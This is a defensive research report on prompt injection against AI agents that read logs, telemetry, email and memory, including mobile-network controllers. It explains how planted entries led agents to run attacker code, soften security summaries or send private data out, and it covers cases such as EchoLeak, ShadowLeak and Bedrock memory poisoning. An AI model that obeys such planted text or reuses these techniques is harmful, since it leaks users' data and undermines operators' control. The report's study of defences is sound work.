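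The operator's instructions also had a large effect. When Shah told the models only to investigate and report, seven of the eight ran the planted command in fewer than 2% of trials. This defence is easy to add, but it rules out automatic repair and did not work for Llama. Instructions to disregard hostile text may be weaker. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, coding agents in Tenet's June tests ran the attacker's code even when told to ignore it. Unlike the models Shah restricted to reporting, those agents were still expected to fix the error.

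### When a low success rate proves little

An attack can also fail because the model never reads the planted text. *The blind sentinel*, by the Emerging Evaluations Project, tested a system that searched a set of logs and passed only the most relevant excerpts to a model to summarise. The planted entry was meant to make the summary give the attacker's contact address as the place to report the problem. The attack succeeded in 16.1% of 2,250 runs on five small open models. The success rate was zero in two of the nine test conditions because the search step never selected the planted entry. It was also zero in two others, even though the entry reached the model every time. Only the latter two conditions are evidence that the models resisted, so a tester should record both whether the planted text reached the model and whether the attack succeeded.

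When the system held only ten logs, a single planted entry succeeded in 60.4% of runs. Sets this small are common. A quiet night or a small company produces few logs, and an analyst investigating an incident narrows the search to a handful of suspicious entries. The attacker's entries are likely to be among them, so a large volume of logs gives little protection during an investigation.

Planted instructions succeeded against Phi-3 Mini in only 2.4% of runs, the lowest rate of any model tested. The project warns against choosing a model on that basis, because a low rate may only mean that the model is poor at following any instructions, including the analyst's.

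The attack's success also depends on the application. AIOpsDoom succeeded in 97% of trials on a social network but 82% on a hotel-booking system. The hotel system's telemetry contained no outside text except the addresses of requested pages, and URL encoding garbled much of the planted text.

Most of the models in these studies are now old, and newer ones may well do better. Pasquini and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 and one of GPT-4.1 from April 2025. GPT-4.1 accepted the false explanations in 84% of trials, compared with 96% for GPT-4o, partly because it more often detected that the log entries looked malformed. The five open models in *The blind sentinel* are small even for their generation. The two Claude models that Shah tested in April 2026 are among the newest in these studies, but Anthropic has since replaced both.

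However, old results can mislead in either direction. Pandey and Bhujang built a simple simulated analyst from earlier findings and compared it with GPT-4o-mini. The simulation predicted that direct commands would hide 92% of attacks in the labelling task, but they hid none from GPT-4o-mini. A company that tested only with direct commands, because those were the strongest attacks in the older literature, would have concluded that its system was safe.

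### Replacing outsiders' text before the agent reads it

AIOpsShield, the defence that Pasquini and colleagues built, removes any text in telemetry that outsiders could have written, whether or not it looks suspicious. It therefore avoids the problem that made the detectors fail, which was having to judge whether a sentence is hostile or false.

Before the agent goes into service, the software identifies which log, metric and trace fields an outsider can write to. It does this by sending a harmless marker into every input it can find on the application's public interface, then searching all the logs, metrics and traces for that marker. It then makes a template for each kind of affected entry, to separate the application's fixed wording from the outsider's part. A language model drafts the templates for loosely structured logs, and the researchers recommend that a person check them. The social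 network needed 84 templates, the hotel system 12 and an online shop 132.

Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield intercepts telemetry before the agent reads it and replaces each value supplied by an outsider with a label, such as "user 12". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one unknown user caused forty errors, but it cannot read what that user typed. The original logs stay intact for engineers.

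The researchers repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, and none succeeded. To test whether the defence impaired normal fault-finding, they gave an agent running GPT-4.1 twelve tasks with no attack, three times each. It succeeded in 17 of 36 attempts with the defence and 18 of 36 without it. This evidence is encouraging but limited. The agent failed five of the tasks every time, with and without the defence, so those tasks could not reveal any loss in performance. All twelve tasks also involved just two types of fault, an unregistered database user and a wrong network port, and text from outsiders would rarely help to diagnose either.

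The protection covers only the fields that the marker reached. If the initial search misses an input, or a later software release adds one, outsiders' text can pass through unchanged. A team should therefore repeat the search after every release. Entries with no regular structure may not fit any template. The defence also does not help against a hostile tool, which can put text into the context by another route.

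AIOpsShield also leaves the events themselves unchanged. In the experiments, 100 web errors within a minute triggered an alert, and anyone on the internet could send enough bad requests to set it off. Even with the defence, an outsider could still control when the agent started work and what its error counts showed. The test on the power-grid monitor by Raval and colleagues showed that false numbers alone can produce a misleading explanation.

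### What each defence costs in lost evidence

Pasquini and colleagues justify removing outsiders' text by arguing that it seldom helps to diagnose faults. In security work, however, that text is often the evidence. When a firewall blocks a request to a customer's website, an analyst judging how serious it was needs to know whether the sender was trying to read a password file, run database commands or just open a page that no longer exists. A model given only "request 31" can't distinguish these cases. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work in security operations centres too, but their results do not show that removing outsiders' text would do as little harm to the analysis there.

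Typed fields are a compromise in which ordinary code examines the text and gives the model its findings in a fixed form, such as the length of the request, the detection rule that it matched and a reference number for the original. The fields can show that somebody attempted a database attack without exposing the model to any of the attacker's text. However, they leave out details that the rules don't cover, so a new kind of attack might appear only as "unclassified" and a person would need to open the original. AIOpsShield's labels are a very simple version of this, and the studies here did not test a richer one.

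Filtering removes only text that looks like an attack, so it keeps more of the evidence, but it caught few attacks in these tests. In *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (2026), a rule-based filter stopped 3 of 20 injections before they reached a Gemma 3 model. Shah tested several commercial and open guardrails on the 32 hostile texts from LogJack. Microsoft's detected one, Google's detected none, and an open-source classifier detected one but also flagged a harmless text. Amazon's did not inspect tool results. The guardrails that did inspect tool results recognised the same texts when Shah presented them outside a log, so buyers should test guardrails on their own logs rather than rely on results for isolated prompts.

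A filter that successfully removes an injected instruction can also destroy evidence. Trying to manipulate the monitoring model is itself an attack that an analyst would want to know about, so the filter should visibly mark where it removed something and keep the original entry.

Pandey and Bhujang compared several defences on the same data. With no defence, the attacks succeeded in 26.6% of cases on average across all tasks and types of planted text. Labelling each field and telling the model that the contents were untrusted data reduced this to 17.3% without losing any evidence. Adding a filter for suspicious words reduced it to 13.2%. Keeping the labels but replacing the filter with a restriction to a few permitted answers reduced it to 11.8%.

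Some attacks succeeded more often than these averages indicate. In the labelling task, false claims of authority succeeded 15% of the time with labelled fields alone and 33% when the researchers also restricted the answers. A check on the form of an answer can confirm that "harmless" is a permitted label, but not that it is the right one. Restricting the answers also gives the analyst a verdict without an explanation.

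Summaries were the hardest output to protect. When the model had no defenses, one type of planted text spoiled 96% of its summaries. The spoiled summaries left the attack out, described it in milder terms or concluded that nobody needed to act. Almost none explicitly called the attack harmless, so software that scanned for a false verdict would have missed nearly all of them. Restricting the summaries to prepared wording lowered the rate to 38%, which is still high for a document that people may read instead of the logs.

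Combining defences helps, but some attacks still get through. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces LogInject, a benchmark of 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them hostile. The attacks tried to hide activity, raise false alarms, extract information or take control of the output. Without defences, they succeeded 83.4% of the time on average across three commercial models, with a maximum of 88.2%. Filtering the input, strengthening the instructions and checking the output together cut successful attacks by 90.4%, leaving a success rate of 8.4%.

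An attacker can send requests with almost no effort, so even that remainder matters. If each attempt had an independent 8.4% chance of success, eight attempts would give about a 50% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.916⁸ ≈ 0.50). Real attempts are not fully independent. In *The blind sentinel*, repeating the planted entry in a set of ten logs lowered the success rate from 60.4% to 13.6%. But an attacker can vary the attempts, and a busy website receives hostile requests all day.

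| Defence | Outsiders' text that the model still reads | Evidence lost | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove free text | None | Everything the stranger wrote, including whether two requests were the same | Not tested separately |
| Replace values with consistent labels | None in the fields that the templates cover | The wording, but not the pattern of repeats | No successful attacks, and 17 of 36 tasks solved against 18 (Pasquini and colleagues) |
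| Filter suspicious text | Everything that the filter does not recognise | Some genuine evidence of attacks | 3 of 20 stopped (*Architecting the Secure AI-SOC*); at most 1 of 32 detected (Shah) |
| Label fields as untrusted | All of it | None | Average success down from 26.6% to 17.3% (Pandey and Bhujang) |
| Label fields and restrict the answers | All of it | The model's explanation | Average success down to 11.8% (Pandey and Bhujang) |

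The best choice depends on the model's job. An agent that repairs faults can usually work without outsiders' words, so consistent labels suit it well, and it is also the agent that can do the most damage. A model that helps security analysts needs more of the text, and it is safer if it can only report. Pandey and Bhujang suggest requiring such a model to cite the specific fields that support any verdict of "harmless", so that an analyst can see whether the verdict rests on the firewall's own record or on something the suspect typed. In *The Weight of Evidence*, another DEF CON poster, Wilson argues more generally that a verdict is only as sound as the evidence behind it, and she classifies the ways an attacker can tamper with what such an agent reads.

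A company that divides the work this way must also control what passes between the two models. If the reporting model sends the repair agent a free-text summary, the summary can include an attacker's false explanation, like the one Seer passed to the coding agent. A fixed set of fields, such as the affected service, the type of fault and a reference to the original entry, leaves much less room for planted text. The type of fault could still be wrong, so the repair agent should confirm it from a source outsiders cannot write to, such as the server's own configuration, before changing anything.

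## Protecting models that control mobile radio networks

A repair agent can check a suspicious diagnosis against a server's own configuration before it acts. A model that controls a mobile radio network has less time to check, because it may make a new decision every few seconds or more often. It also reads a database that several other programs can write to, so it is harder to establish where each piece of text came from.

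### Controllers, applications and shared data

The radio access network (RAN) is the part of a mobile network that connects phones to the operator's central systems. Operators traditionally bought each base station as a closed product from one manufacturer. Open RAN splits the base station into parts that different companies can supply, with published interfaces between them. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry body, writes the specifications.

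Open RAN also adds two controllers, which run applications from outside companies much as a phone runs apps. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the controllers divide the work by speed. The near-real-time controller makes decisions in 10 milliseconds to one second. Its applications, called xApps, receive measurements from the base stations and send back control actions. The non-real-time controller takes more than a second per decision. Its applications, called rApps, use data from the whole network and set policies for the xApps.

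The xApps exchange data through the shared data layer, a database in the faster controller. One xApp might write a congestion forecast there, and another might read it when deciding where to send traffic. Mayhoub and colleagues point out that one application's predictions and decisions can become another's input, so an error can persist after the application that made it has stopped running.

An operator can also divide its network into slices, which are virtual networks that each serve one kind of traffic. Slices share radio capacity, which the base station allocates in units called physical resource blocks. When capacity is short, giving more blocks to one slice leaves fewer for the others. An attacker who influences the allocation can therefore cut off important users without disabling any equipment.

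### Where the language models are

Most xApps and rApps process numbers with fixed rules or conventional machine learning. A language model lets operators state their goals in ordinary words and can use material that other programs can't interpret. Mayhoub and colleagues list intents, logs, policies, technical standards, tool descriptions and past decisions among the inputs such systems need, and outsiders could write into several of these.

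The survey describes twelve research systems that use language models. Four put a model in the faster controller. In one of these, LLM-xApp, GPT-4 divides radio capacity between slices. The other eight use models for slower planning and management, and two of those require a person to approve changes. *Agentic Open RAN* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the model out of the fast loop. Its model turns the operator's goals into fixed-format policies, and ordinary code applies them.

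Operators already run third-party rApps. AT&T put one on its live network in July 2025, according to *AT&T deploys third-party rApp on live network using Ericsson AI platform* (Sbeglia Nin, 2025), though nothing indicates that the rApp used a language model. A closer example is an Ericsson service that Vivo, which has about 103 million connections, was testing early in 2026, according to TelecomTV's *Vivo Brazil puts Ericsson’s Agentic rApp as a Service to the test*. The service translates staff's requests into instructions for AI agents and connects to the slower controller.

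Nokia and Google Cloud are adding six agents to Nokia's network-assurance software during 2026 and 2027, according to De Looper (2026), in *Nokia, Google Cloud put Gemini agents in network ops*. Blackman (2026), in *Where the agentic world kicks in*, reports that Verizon is also moving from scripted radio automation to agents. In *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), the NGMN Alliance, an association of mobile operators, expects agents to work on complex decisions outside the real-time loop.

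Language models in the faster controller are therefore still a research idea, while those in the slower layer are approaching everyday use. People have more time to intervene in the slower layer, but the models there also read more free text, such as fault tickets and equipment logs.

### How PromptGuard checks a prompt

Wang, Wu and colleagues presented *PROMPTGUARD*, a defence for the faster controller, at a security workshop in February 2026. PromptGuard is an xApp that inspects every prompt before it reaches the model that allocates radio capacity.

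The researchers represent the allocation as rₖ = F(xₖ), where F is the language model and xₖ is the prompt for decision number k. Software writes this prompt from current telemetry, past states and other context in the shared data layer. The output rₖ lists how many resource blocks each slice will receive, and the total cannot exceed the number available.

The attacker cannot alter the base station, the controller or the model, but can add text to the data from which the software builds the prompt. The aim is to change rₖ so that high-priority slices fail. Wang and colleagues distinguish three classes of attack:

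- Status deception adds false telemetry, so that the model misjudges the state of the network.
- Instruction injection adds commands about what the model should do.
- Context override adds commands together with text meant to cancel the operator's policy.

PromptGuard uses a second language model to separate each prompt into description and commands. It then estimates α, the probability that the commands go beyond the intentions that the operator permits, and blocks the prompt unless α is below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold at 0.7, so a prompt with an estimated 65% chance of containing an unauthorised command would still reach the allocating model.

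After blocking a prompt, PromptGuard can respond in three ways. It can delete the commands and forward the description, which keeps the model working. It can send the controller a request to temporarily isolate the source, such as a user's device or another xApp. Or it can bypass the language model and use ordinary code to allocate the blocks by a fixed rule.

The fixed rule is the most useful of these, because it keeps the network running without a model that an attacker may be influencing. But all three responses depend on PromptGuard detecting the attack, and its score measures only unauthorised commands. Status deception need not contain a command, and a false measurement would count as description, so PromptGuard could pass it to the model. The fixed rule also uses the description as its input, so it could allocate capacity based on the same false figure. Pasquini and colleagues found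 the same weakness in detectors that look for commands.

### A small test with a blunt attack

Wang and colleagues tested PromptGuard on OAIC, an open-source platform for Open RAN experiments, with two users on separate slices. The high-priority user requested 30 megabits per second (Mbps) and the other requested 10. The system first split capacity evenly, which gave the high-priority user 15 Mbps. If the other user received about the same, the cell could not meet both requests, and the model had to choose how to divide the capacity.

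The model began adjusting the allocation after about 150 seconds, and the researchers injected the hostile text at about 220 seconds. With PromptGuard running, the high-priority user kept about 25 Mbps. That user's rate did not recover properly without a defence, or with either of two statistical defences. One looked for improbable wording in the prompt, and the other for unusual swings in the model's decisions.

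The researchers also scored the high-priority user's rate with the formula U = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.9(rate − 30 + 6.5))) and set 0.6 as the minimum acceptable score. A rate of 25 Mbps scores about 0.79, which passes, while 15 Mbps scores almost zero. A score of 0.6 corresponds to about 24 Mbps, so the protected user exceeded the minimum by only about 1 Mbps.

This is evidence that a guard model can recognise an obvious attack and keep a priority user connected, but it is weak evidence for anything broader. The researchers do not report a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or the number of repeated runs, and they do not separate the results by class of attack. The only example they print explicitly tells the model to disregard its instructions. They leave attackers who adapt their text to the defence for future work. Such attackers matter especially here because the guard is itself a language model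 reading hostile text, so it could be manipulated in the same way.

The test also doesn't establish how fast the defence is. Wang and colleagues state that PromptGuard meets Open RAN's time limits, but they give no timings, and in their experiment the interval between decisions depended on how long the models took to respond. Gajjar and Shah (2026) note in *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* that a language model often needs hundreds of milliseconds to respond. PromptGuard adds another model's response before each decision, and the faster controller has at most one second for both responses. Wang and colleagues designed the guard to run locally, but they tested it with GPT-4o through a university's online service.

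OpenAI's o3 did worse than GPT-4o as the guard. The paper attributes this to GPT-4o being trained to prioritise some instructions over others, but it did not test that explanation. Because o3 reasons at length before answering, a slower response could also have contributed. Both models are now old, so the comparison offers little help in choosing a guard today.

The comparison left out a simpler defence, which is to check the format of the inputs with ordinary code. In the printed example, the legitimate data consist of requested speeds and priority levels, and the injected sentence is in the same block of text as the operator's objective. Code that accepted only a number for each speed and "high" or "low" for each priority would have excluded the sentence without judging its meaning. Raval and colleagues suggested a similar check for the source field in the power-grid monitor. Such checks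 would not stop a false number, and they would not work for a model that needs to read engineers' notes. But where an xApp's inputs are all measurements and fixed labels, a team should restrict them this way before adding a second model.

### What Open RAN's existing security covers

In the PromptGuard paper, Wang and colleagues argue that an injection can succeed "without violating interface authentication or message integrity guarantees". This is the paper's most important argument, and it does not depend on the experiment. For example, an approved xApp might collect fault reports from phones and write them to the shared data layer, including one in which an attacker has placed a sentence addressed to the allocating model. The xApp proves its identity, the connection delivers the report unchanged, and the database accepts it from an authorised writer. The model receives the attacker's sentence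 even though every check has worked correctly.

Open RAN's specifications already require many such checks, which Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*. An xApp needs a certificate signed by the operator and must connect by mutual TLS, a form of the website security protocol in which both sides present certificates. The controller must also authenticate the xApp before giving it access to shared data. The table lists the main requirements for xApps, with the O-RAN Alliance's reference numbers, and what each does not cover for a language model.

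| Requirement | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed software package (SEC-CTL-NEAR-RT-1) | The package has not changed since it was signed | Whether the xApp copies outsiders' text into its output |
| Identifier tied to credentials (REQ-SEC-XAPP-3) | Which xApp is registering | Who wrote the text that the xApp passes on |
| Mutual TLS (REQ-SEC-NEAR-RT-3 and SEC-CTL-NEAR-RT-12) | Who is at each end, and that nobody altered the message on the way | Whether the message already contained an injection |
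| Authentication for the shared data layer (REQ-SEC-NEAR-RT-1) | That the program requesting access is a registered xApp | Whether the text that it writes is safe for a model |
| Access according to role or attributes | Which data each xApp may use | Whether an outsider supplied those data |

Similar rules apply to rApps. These requirements are still worth enforcing because they stop outsiders from writing to the database directly. Access rules can also reduce the number of programs that can reach the model. Gajjar and colleagues warn about roles that let an application write telemetry it only needs to read. A team should check which xApps can write to each field that enters a prompt and remove that permission from any that don't need it.

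A particular controller may not meet the requirements in the specification. *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* (2025) cites a study by the O-RAN Alliance's own security group that found no robust authentication or authorisation for databases, including the shared data layer. Products may lag behind the specification, or the study may describe an earlier stage of it. Either way, a buyer should test whether an unregistered program can write to the database.

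Some protection has to operate after an xApp has passed its initial checks. In *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework*, Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues (2025) combined a detector for measurements that do not fit the recent pattern with message inspection and a check that running xApps have not been altered. Together, these defences added less than 80 milliseconds of delay for a network with 500 user devices. They were not designed for language models, but a similar detector could catch some of the false telemetry that PromptGuard's search for commands would miss.

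### Could an injection spread across the network?

The radio network is one of several domains in an operator's system. Others include the transport network, which carries traffic between sites, and the core network, which manages subscribers and connections. Engineers usually automate each domain separately, which limits how far a mistake can spread. Agents that share information across domains could let a mistake in one affect the others.

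Gajjar and Shah raise this warning about TeleMCP, a version of the Model Context Protocol for telecoms that gives agents in all three domains a common way to exchange context. They argue that a hostile entry in a device's crash report or system log could influence an agent at the edge of the network and then spread to the others through the shared protocol. Their experiment found that TeleMCP reduced the text the model had to process by about 81% compared with ordinary MCP, but it did not test whether an injection spread.

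An attack would spread to another domain only if the radio agent passed on the hostile text or a false conclusion drawn from it, and the next agent believed or obeyed it and had a tool that could do damage. Tenet's demonstration with Sentry showed a similar handover outside telecoms, in which a coding agent trusted a false diagnosis from another agent, Seer. TeleMCP might make the handover harder because it filters and structures telemetry before a model reads it. But Gajjar, Shah and others designed it this way to reduce processing, and the size of that reduction doesn't show how much outsiders' text remains.

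Gajjar and Shah want language models to coordinate future mobile networks, which gives the warning some weight. But they conclude that such systems will remain too vulnerable for real-world use without provable limits on what the models can do. They suggest treating the model's output as a proposal that other software must verify before anything changes.

Under operators' plans, injected text could also pass between domains without TeleMCP. In one example from the NGMN Alliance, a customer's incident ticket prompts a cross-domain agent to delegate work to agents for the radio and core networks. If the ticket includes the customer's own words, text from an outsider first reaches the cross-domain agent, which has the broadest reach. The NGMN Alliance also finds that current frameworks do not define how to handle security risks specific to AI agents or manage agents' identities across domains.

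Bose and Adyapak (2026), in *A Survey of Security, Privacy, and Ethics of Large Language Models*, reach a similar view from inside the industry. Both work at Ericsson, which sells the service that Vivo was testing. They list prompt injection as the main risk when models read network logs, and exposed configurations as the result. They also warn that a compromised agent could direct other agents to retrieve sensitive logs or change workflows. They describe telecom companies' defences as immature and note that many firms rely on outside companies' models. Their survey reviews other work and contains no attack tests, so it is evidence that people in the industry take the risk seriously, but it doesn't measure how often such attacks would succeed.

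Bose and Adyapak recommend guardrails, content filters and prompt moderation for network logs, but Shah's results with LogJack give little reason to rely on these. Two of the survey's other recommendations are better suited to hostile text that spreads between agents. Engineers can record each agent's actions and what led to them, so that they can trace which other agents a hostile entry has affected. They can also validate every action before a tool runs, which could stop a harmful change even after the text has passed through several agents.

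## Working out what information could leak

Injected text can do harm even when nothing in the network changes. A model that can read customer records and contact an outside server could send those records to an attacker. A team can estimate this exposure without running any attacks by listing what the model can read, every way its output or tool calls can leave the organisation, and the untrusted text it reads in the same session (a stretch of work that shares one context).

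### Why a leak needs three conditions

The procedure is based on a rule from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) by the programmer Simon Willison. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads content the attacker could control, and can communicate with the outside world.

Data can leak when a model reads untrusted content, has access to private data and has a route for sending data out. The attacker puts instructions in the untrusted content, and the model follows them by sending the private data out. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the leak. Without an outward route, for example, the data stays inside even if the model follows the attacker's instructions.

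This is more dependable than trying to recognise hostile text, because it works however the attacker words the instructions. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security. He also notes that when researchers report such a leak, the vendor usually fixes it by blocking the route the data would take out.

A company that combines tools from several suppliers has to apply the rule itself, since no single supplier sees the whole combination. A single tool can also create all three conditions. Willison gives the example of an MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The server could read problem reports that anyone can file, read private code and publish proposed changes.

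The rule covers only theft by an outsider who plants text. An agent with no outward route could still restart the wrong service, and a model can disclose something by mistake without any attacker. Whether a route counts as outward also depends on the data. A report sent to every employee is an outward route for salary records.

### Making the three lists

The team should make the lists separately for each job the model does. The first list covers everything the model can read:

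| Information | How the model gets it | What an outsider could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Developer instructions | The application puts them in every context | The assistant's rules and limits |
| Conversation history | The application sends it again at each turn | What the staff are working on |
| Stored memory | The application loads it when a session starts | Details from earlier sessions |
| Credentials | Configuration files, logs or the computer the agent runs on | A way into other systems |
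| Customer records | A database tool | Names, addresses and contracts |
| Network topology | An inventory or monitoring tool | Which devices exist and how they connect |

The list of information that could leak should include everything the tools could fetch, even if the model rarely fetches it, because an attacker can ask for something that no employee would.

The second list covers the ways information can leave the system. Emails and customer-visible tickets are easy to spot. Willison adds any tool that makes a web request, any image the application loads and any link a user might click. A tool for reading web pages belongs on the list because every page request contacts someone else's server. Messages to other agents also belong on it if those agents can send information out.

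The third list comes from the inventory of channels. It contains every input in the session that an outsider can write to, including any notes the agent made after reading an outsider's text.

The team then pairs each kind of information with each outward route. If a session includes any untrusted text, r kinds of information and w routes give r × w possible paths. Otherwise, there are none. Closing one route removes r paths, and withdrawing one kind of information removes w. Cleaning up one of several untrusted inputs removes no paths, because an attacker needs only one input. The count weights all paths equally, so the team still has to consider how sensitive the data is and who could receive it.

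### Two assistants that could leak email

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. Aim Labs, a security research group, found that an outsider could exploit it by sending an employee an email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) reports that anything in Copilot's context could leak. That included the chat history, any company document or message that Copilot had retrieved, and details loaded in advance, such as the user's name.

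Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee did not have to open the email or click anything. But Copilot had to retrieve the email while answering one of the employee's questions. An agent that reads new messages on a schedule would read the email without the employee asking anything.

Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's vulnerability record, which gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it in the wild and that customers did not need to act, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

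Ravia knew of no setting that would have let an administrator prevent the attack, so customers who kept using Copilot depended on Microsoft to fix the flaw. Since fixing it, Microsoft has published records of other Copilot flaws that could disclose information, including *CVE 2026 42824* and *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, both of which it has fully mitigated.

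Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that browses the web and can read a user's Gmail inbox. A planted email could make the agent send names, addresses and other private details from the inbox to an attacker's server. The user only had to request an ordinary task, such as a summary of the day's emails. The simplest version of the attack worked about half the time. The researchers expected other connected sources, such as Google Drive and SharePoint, to be exposed in the same way, but demonstrated the attack only on Gmail.

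In this case the data left from OpenAI's servers and never crossed the customer's network, so a company could block every unapproved address at its firewall and still miss the leak. The list of routes by which data could leave should therefore record whose computers make each request.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI had fixed it by early August and marked it as resolved on 3 September, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*. Radware had seen no real misuse, but this is weak reassurance because Radware also said an attack would have left the customer almost no evidence. OpenAI could have checked its own servers, but its statement to The Record did not mention misuse.

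### Leaks through logs, forms and tool connections

Companies use Grafana to monitor their infrastructure, and some also keep financial figures and customer records there. The security firm Noma disclosed GrafanaGhost in April 2026. CyberScoop's *‘GrafanaGhost’ bypasses Grafana’s AI defenses without leaving a trace* reports Noma's finding that planted instructions could make Grafana's AI features send such data to an outside server while loading an image.

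Grafana Labs fixed a flaw in the component that displays images but disputes Noma's claim that the attack needed no user action. Joe McManus, the company's security chief, said in a statement published in Hackread's *GrafanaGhost Vulnerability Allows Silent Data Theft via AI Injection* that a user would have had to tell the assistant repeatedly to follow malicious instructions in the logs, even after it had warned about them. He added that there was no evidence of misuse and that no data had leaked from Grafana Cloud.

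The two companies disagree about how likely a leak was, but an exposure estimate should include this path because the assistant read logs containing outsiders' text, had access to private data and could load outside images. If McManus is right about the warnings, the team can rank the path lower, though another model might not give those warnings.

A case from September 2026 is less disputed. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes SalesBleed, a set of flaws in the AI agents that Salesforce offers with its customer-records software. Researchers at Zenity Labs planted instructions through a public form for sales enquiries. Salesforce stored the entry as a customer record, and the agent followed the instructions when it later processed the record during its normal work. The attack needed no click or login.

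Zenity's test extracted company names and deal sizes, but the researchers noted that it could have requested anything the agent's query tool could reach, including accounts and contacts. Salesforce's existing control to stop data from leaving through links failed, and Salesforce finished repairing it on 18 August. Poireault mentions no real misuse.

Tool connections can also put credentials at risk. VPN Central's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code* reports that in Tenet's tests with false Sentry error reports, coding agents could expose credentials for cloud services, source code and server clusters. Tenet says it collected only limited metadata and stole no secrets. According to the news site Forkast, Tenet also says that Sentry declined to fix the root cause and called the problem "technically not defensible". A company that connects such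 a service to an agent therefore has to block this kind of attack itself.

### When planted text stays in memory

An agent with a memory can read hostile text in one session and leak data in another. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this in October 2025. The team built a travel assistant with Amazon Bedrock, a service for building AI applications, and switched on the memory feature.

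In the demonstration, a user asked the assistant to read a web page that the attacker had recommended. The page contained hidden instructions, but the assistant's answer looked normal. When the session ended, a model summarised the conversation for the assistant's memory, and the hidden text caused it to include the attacker's instructions. Several days later, the user returned to book a trip, and Bedrock loaded the summary into the new session. The assistant made the booking, but it also sent the details to the attacker's server, using the same tool it had used to read the page.

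The planted text arrived as a tool result, which would have no authority under OpenAI's rule for its own models. But Bedrock places stored summaries among the system instructions, which models are more likely to follow. An attacker who could only write a web page had therefore written part of the agent's system instructions.

Bedrock can keep memories for up to 365 days, so blocking the original page would not have ended the attack. Someone would have had to find and delete the stored entry. Unit 42 gave each user a separate memory, which limited the damage to one person. With a shared memory, the same entry could have affected every user.

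Unit 42 showed that the attack is possible but did not measure how often it succeeds, and it left Bedrock's guardrails off. Amazon replied that customers can easily reduce the risk by turning on the guardrail for prompt attacks, and Unit 42 agrees that Bedrock's built-in protections can mitigate this attack. Teams still have reason to test whether the guardrail works on their own systems, because the planted text arrived in a tool result, and Amazon's guardrail did not check tool results in Shah's tests.

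Unit 42 also recommends limiting which sites the agent can visit. Here, a short list of approved travel sites would probably have blocked both the hostile page and the later leak, because the assistant used the same tool to open the page and to leak the data.

A stored entry can also mislead an agent without containing any commands. ITPro lists fake support contacts, suppliers and approval chains among the false information that could end up in an agent's memory.

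### Leaks that reveal no content

Some leaks reveal only that something exists. If a customer asks an assistant about a fraud investigation and it replies that it cannot discuss the investigation, the reply confirms that there is one. The application can prevent this by giving the model the same response for a forbidden record as for a missing one. An error message that names an internal server similarly reveals part of the network's topology.

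An agent can also reveal which tools it has. In *Breaking AI Agents*, a 2025 conference talk, Chen and Lu showed that an attacker could make a Bedrock agent disclose its functions and the input formats of its tools. This was the reconnaissance stage of an attack that later used the tools directly. Bedrock's default instructions, which Unit 42 published, forbid the agent from disclosing anything about its tools, so a written rule was not enough to keep them secret. Teams should assume that outsiders can learn the tool list, so they should keep passwords and internal addresses out of tool descriptions and developer instructions.

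The fact that a company uses an AI agent can itself leak. Andrews found that some websites classify visitors as AI bots, so an agent may reveal its presence by fetching an attacker's page, even before it sends any private data.

These leaks usually do less direct harm than the loss of customer records, but they can help an attacker plan. They also need their own entries in the estimate because they require different defences. Software that scans outgoing messages for passwords or card numbers will not detect a leak that consists only of the word "yes".

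### A worked example

Suppose an internet provider runs an assistant that helps its engineers diagnose faults. The assistant can read the customer records, a map of the network and the firewall log. It can send information out by fetching any web page, which it does to look up error codes, and by opening tickets with an equipment supplier, whose replies go only to the engineers. The chat window displays plain text without links or images, and the assistant keeps no memory.

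Staff write and check everything in the customer records and the map. The firewall log repeats text from strangers' requests, and anyone could have written the web pages. Each session therefore contains untrusted text, and three data sources and two routes give six paths. The company compares four restrictions, each applied alone:

| Restriction | Paths left | Who could still receive data | What the company gives up |
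|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | Anyone with a web server, and the supplier | Nothing |
| Withdraw the customer records | 4 | Anyone with a web server, and the supplier | Seeing which customers a fault affects |
| Replace strangers' text in the log with labels | 6 | Anyone with a web server, and the supplier | The wording of blocked requests |
| Have an engineer approve every supplier ticket | 3, plus any leak that the engineer misses | Anyone with a web server | Speed |
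| Replace web access with an internal copy of the manuals | 3 | The supplier | The newest pages |

The internal copy is the best single restriction. Requiring approval for tickets would leave just as many paths open as the internal copy does, but those paths could carry data to anyone on the internet. The internal copy limits the data to one known company, and an attacker outside that company would also need a way to read its tickets.

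The internal copy also makes it more useful to label strangers' text in the log. Labelling removed no paths by itself, because the assistant still read web pages. If engineers have checked the manuals, the log is now the only untrusted input, and labelling strangers' text there removes the last three paths, provided the labels cover every field that a stranger can write to.

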